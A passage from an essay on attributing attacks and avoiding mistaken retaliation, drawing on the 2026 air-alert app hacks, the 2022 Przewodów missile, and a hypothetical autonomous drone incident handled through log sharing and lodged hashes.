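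Two groups soon claimed the hacks. *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a previously unknown group called Hitcore Corp took credit for hacking the Ukrainian app, and that DC8044, a group that says it is based in Kyiv, took credit for hacking the Russian one and published technical details. Retaliation explains the two attacks at least as well as a single outsider does. Within about 90 minutes of the first alert, Hitcore was saying that it had got in through an administrator's computer, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru (2026). Two days later, the Ukrainian app's developers announced that unknown people had broken into the duty operator's control panel, as 24 Kanal (2026) reported. The match gives Hitcore's claim some support, although a group that was not involved might have guessed this, because an operator's account is an obvious way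 in.

Even if both claims are true, it is still unclear whether a government directed either group. DSnews.ua (2026) reports that on 4 November a Ukrainian official blamed Russian hackers without giving evidence, and neither government appears to have published any since. This uncertainty did little harm because everyone already knew the warnings were false.

### What to do while waiting

Evidence needs to be protected before anyone argues about who was responsible. Warning crews should save the raw sensor recordings, and police should close off the impact site. If there is time, technicians should copy a hacked computer's working memory before switching it off, because losing power erases it. Air Alert's engineers switched off their servers and the operator's panel and restored the main services within two hours. That was right for a public warning system, even though it would have erased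 any working memory they had not copied.

The government should then share whatever others can check, such as the time, the coordinates, the flight path and photographs of serial numbers. It can round the figures to hide how good its radars are. It can also give the data to a country the adversary trusts.

Questions to the adversary should be specific, because a general one such as "Did you attack Poland?" invites a bare denial, which is not very convincing. It would be better to ask whether any Russian unit fired within 100 kilometres of Przewodów between 3:20 and 3:45 p.m., what it was aiming at, and whether any missile went astray. An innocent government can answer these questions from its records, whereas a guilty one has to invent details that radar data may contradict. The questions should also be sent in writing by more than one route, since a telephone call may fail, as Milley's did.

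While it waits, the government should avoid moves that look like preparation for an attack. Poland reasonably raised the readiness of some units that evening, but Russian officers could have misread this. Switching on air-defence radars is fairly safe, but putting bombers in the air or sending missile submarines to sea is not. A government that thinks it must do either should first tell the adversary why.

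Saying publicly that the inquiry is open tells the adversary that there is still time to explain. Ryder did this well with "let's get the facts and then we'll go from there". General James McConville, the US Army's chief of staff, urged everyone to remain calm because strong militaries can "misconstrue what happened" (Ward, Berg and Ukenye, 2022, *‘Remain calm’ after Poland missile hit*). Austin was less careful when he said that Russia bore ultimate responsibility whatever the final conclusions (Stars and Stripes, 2022). This let him support Ukraine without saying who had fired the missile, but officials in Moscow may have taken it as a verdict. A government would be clearer if it stated what it knows, what it doesn't know and when it will speak again.

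The leader should set a review time that fits the evidence, perhaps twelve hours for radar tracks and three days for a first report on the debris. He should tell his staff in advance which findings would change his mind. Otherwise the review may turn into a deadline for retaliation. For the same reason, he should publicly announce when he will make his next statement, but not when he will act.

### When a machine acted without orders

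If an armed drone that chooses its own targets sinks a foreign patrol boat, the government that owns the drone may blame faulty software, but a government that had planned the attack would give the same excuse. To be believed, the owner has to disclose something a guilty government would want to keep secret. It should identify the fault, hand over the drone's log of sensor data and commands, say how many other drones run the same software, and park those drones where the adversary's satellites can see them.

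Armed forces will hate sharing a drone's log, because it shows an enemy how to fool or stop their drones. But that risk makes the explanation convincing, since few attackers would help an enemy disable their fleet just after starting a fight. The owner could reduce the risk by showing the log only to a third country that both sides trust.

The adversary may suspect that the log is a forgery, so the owner can prepare by computing a hash of each hour's log and lodging it with the third country. A hash is a short number $h = H(\text{log})$ that, for all practical purposes, changes if anyone alters a single character. After an incident, the third country computes the hash of the log it receives and compares the result with the hash lodged earlier. A match shows that nobody has edited the log since the hash was lodged. It doesn't show that the log was accurate to begin with, because a government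 could have falsified it before computing the hash.

The owner may also not know what happened, because a hacker could have taken over the drone. It should then say so at once, even though this is humiliating, and explain how to recognise the other drones. If it can't recall them, it should add that it won't treat shooting them down as an attack. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would suit such a message.

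### Can a government afford to wait?

Delay can look like weakness, and Khrushchev seems to have read Kennedy's unexplained restraint that way in 1962. A government that announces an inquiry and a time for review is much harder to misread. Retaliating against Russia for the missile that hit Poland in 2022 would have been a disaster, because the missile was not Russian. Critics could still argue that NATO's patience then encouraged the Russian drones of 2025, though the two events were nearly three years apart.

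An attacker could also use the delay to strike again. Let $q$ be the chance that the government currently suspects the wrong country, and $r$ the chance that evidence due by the review time would correct the mistake. Let $h$ be the chance of a second attack that immediate retaliation would have prevented. If $W$ is the harm of retaliating against the wrong country and $S$ the harm of the second attack, waiting is better when

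$$q \, r \, W > h \, S$$

With invented values of 20 per cent for $q$, 70 per cent for $r$ and 5 per cent for $h$, waiting is better unless the second attack would do almost three times as much harm as a war with the wrong country. If $h$ is 50 per cent, waiting is better only if a war with the wrong country would do more than three and a half times as much harm as the second attack. The objection is therefore strong when attacks are arriving one after another and retaliation would stop them, but weak after a single explosion, particularly if the government can use the time to protect its forces and people.

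Some inquiries end without an answer that everyone accepts. Scientists still argue about the flash of 1979, which many believe was an Israeli nuclear test. North Korea denies sinking the *Cheonan*, and China and Russia never endorsed the finding against it. A government can still take measures that make sense whoever was responsible. Within a week of the explosion at Przewodów, for example, Germany offered Poland Patriot air-defence batteries. But a leader who ordered nuclear retaliation when 60 per cent sure of the culprit would be accepting a 40 per cent chance of killing huge numbers of people in an innocent country. He can instead keep investigating and punish the culprit later, as happened after a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland in December 1988. Prosecutors took almost three years to charge two Libyans, and Libya accepted responsibility in 2003, after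 years of sanctions.
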